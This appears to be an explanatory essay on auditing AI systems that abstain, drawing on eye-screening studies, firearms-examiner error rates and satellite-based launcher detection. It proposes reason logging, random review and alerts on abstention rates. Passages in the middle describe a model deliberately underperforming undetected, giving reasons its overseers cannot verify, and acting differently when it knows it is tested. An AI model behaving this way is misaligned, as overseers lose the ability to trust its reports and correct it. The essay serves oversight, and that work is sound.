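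The overall figure rises by 7 points, but the gap between desert and forest grows from 20 points to 32. This can happen if the system is often confidently wrong in forests, perhaps because it mistakes logging trucks for launchers. The threshold then removes many correct low-confidence answers and keeps the confident errors.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining can widen accuracy gaps between groups. It called this effect "insidious" because abstaining appears to work well until someone checks the results for each group. Abstaining could still work well for models that are equally accurate across groups without it, so developers should try to close any accuracy gap before they add an abstention threshold.

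Later eye-screening studies confirm that abstentions are more common for some groups of patients than others, but they did not test whether abstaining widens gaps in accuracy. In the Indian sample, the system rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. The Hospitalist reports a study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialist clinics had a trained photographer, so training the assistants might help more than adjusting the AI.

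### An abstention leaves no judgment to score

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases and report that the same gun fired both, that different guns did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. They have argued for years about how to count the inconclusive results. According to Scientific American's *The Field of Firearms Forensics Is Flawed*, studies typically report error rates of around 1% or less.

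Those rates depend on how inconclusive findings are counted. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets, with the two bullets in each pair fired from different guns. They get 60 right, wrongly match 1 and call 39 inconclusive, although 15 of those 39 had marks clear enough to decide.

| How testers count the 39 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| As cases, but not as errors | 1% |
| Not at all | 1.6% |
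| As errors if the marks were clear enough | 16% |
| As errors in every case | 40% |

Some argue that inconclusive findings should count as potential errors, because "there isn't enough here to decide" is itself a decision, and a wrong one if the marks were clear. If testers ignore such findings, an examiner can get a near-perfect score by declining to decide every hard pair. Gutierrez argues in *Bowling with Bumper Rails* that the field's low error rates come only from avoiding challenging comparisons.

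The opposing argument is that an examiner who reports an inconclusive finding makes no claim about the gun, so the finding can't be false. Counting it as an error would also encourage examiners to guess from poor marks, and a wrong match could help convict an innocent person.

Each side defends a different measure. A court that hears of a match needs the error rate among matches, while a laboratory that wants to know whether its examiners avoid hard cases needs the share of inconclusive findings that were unnecessary. An overseer of an AI system needs both kinds of figure and also benefits from knowing when the system abstains. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas found that in some regions, examiners called comparisons inconclusive notably more often when the items came from different sources. In those regions, an inconclusive finding is weak evidence that the guns were different, although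 a jury might take it as neutral.

An abstention rate measured in tests may not reflect ordinary work. A laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its examiners' caseload. Undark (2026) reports that when examiners spotted a mock case, they appeared to call more comparisons inconclusive. If testers ignored the inconclusive findings, the examiners might look more accurate just because they knew they were being tested. Overseers of an AI system should likewise compare its abstention rate in tests with its rate in daily use.

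### Reasons that an overseer can't verify

A system that says "the image is too cloudy" may be unable to answer, or it may be able to answer but decline, perhaps because of its training or the wording of the question. Overseers can't tell which from the reply alone, and any explanation they ask for comes from the same system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, a model's deliberate underperformance could go undetected.

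Overseers should therefore check the stated reason against something the model did not write. If the reason is cloud, software can measure the cloud cover. If the reason is a missing file, the log should show a failed attempt to open it. Overseers can also give the same case to a person or a different model, or include some images that clearly support an answer. If the system declines 2% of these clear images at most sites but 30% at one type of site, poor evidence does not explain the difference.

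These checks can reveal that a reason is wrong but can't prove that it is right, because an image may really be cloudy while the system declines for some other reason. Overseers can tolerate that uncertainty for a single abstention at an unimportant site, but not where a pattern of abstentions would keep them from seeing a whole class of activity.

### Opponents who spoil the evidence

Anyone who can degrade the evidence can make the system abstain. A launcher crew, for example, can hide its launcher with smoke or netting. If convoys always proceed after an abstention, the crew has a reason to cause one. It could also hide empty sites to waste the reviewers' time. If staff can review 40 abstentions a day and the crew's side causes 200, reviewing them all will take five days.

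An opponent gains less by hiding evidence when the system estimates than when it abstains. Hiding a whole site can only return the estimate to the 30% from past reporting, and a commander whose threshold is 25% will still move the convoy.

An obscured view of a site may also be evidence of a launcher, because crews hide launchers. Suppose 30% of sites have launchers, and something obscures 90% of those sites but only 30% of empty ones. An obscured site then has a 56% chance of having a launcher. A system that abstains with "image obscured" leaves the overseer to work this out, so it should at least record whether weather, smoke or netting obscured the site.

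### Logging and reviewing abstentions

Most of these losses are smaller if each abstention comes with a stated reason and a gap record. The reason should distinguish poor evidence from a policy refusal and a technical fault, since different people handle each one. The system should also log the estimate it would have given, so overseers can open it and later compare it with what was found at the site.

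Someone should also review a random sample of abstentions. The last example of scoring included a system that abstained 400 times, 175 of them needlessly. Its overseers would not know how many were needless. If they reviewed 50 abstentions picked at random, they would probably find about 22 needless ones, which would put the share at 44%, give or take about 13 points. At half an hour each, the review would take 25 hours. Staff should not pick the cases themselves, because they would probably choose the interesting ones.

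The Indian eye programme is a model for this. About once a quarter, it drew around 400 images at random from all uses of the system, and three specialists graded each one. The sample included images the system had rejected, so the grades could show whether specialists were able to read them. For satellite images, reviewers can judge whether the evidence supported an answer, but they may need a later clear image to learn what was there.

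Alerts for unusual abstention rates can catch problems between reviews. Suppose a system normally abstains on 20% of images, then abstains on 12 of 20 images from one region in a day. If the images were independent, chance would produce at least that many abstentions about once in 10,000 days. But one bank of cloud can cover every site in a region, so the software should check weather records before it raises an alert. If the sky was clear, the cause might be a faulty camera, a software update or an opponent. The same kind of alert, applied to groups of people, would have shown the high rejection rate among older patients.

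### Whether a logged guess will influence decisions

The main objection to logging estimates is that a busy analyst may open the log and adopt an answer that the system withheld because it had too little confidence in it. The wildlife experiment supports this worry, since people did worse when they saw the AI's guess, even if they also knew that the AI had abstained.

Overseers can limit the effect by controlling when the log opens. An analyst could record a judgment before seeing the system's estimate, and software could note any later change to the judgment. Testers can score the logged estimates in bulk without showing them to the people who decide. In an emergency, an overseer could open the log early and record why.

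The experiment also tested unusually bad guesses. People saw only "animal" or "no animal", without a probability, from an AI that was right half the time on those images. An estimate such as "about 22%, with 60% of the site unseen" gives more information and may mislead fewer people, though that also needs testing. RetCAD's scores for poor-quality eye images were also useful enough to include in referral decisions.

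Whether to keep the log closed to analysts therefore depends on how accurate its estimates are. If they prove closer to the truth than past reporting alone, the system has been abstaining too often and should report its estimates along with the gaps in the evidence. If they prove less accurate, analysts should not see them before making a decision, but developers can use them to find out what the system gets wrong.
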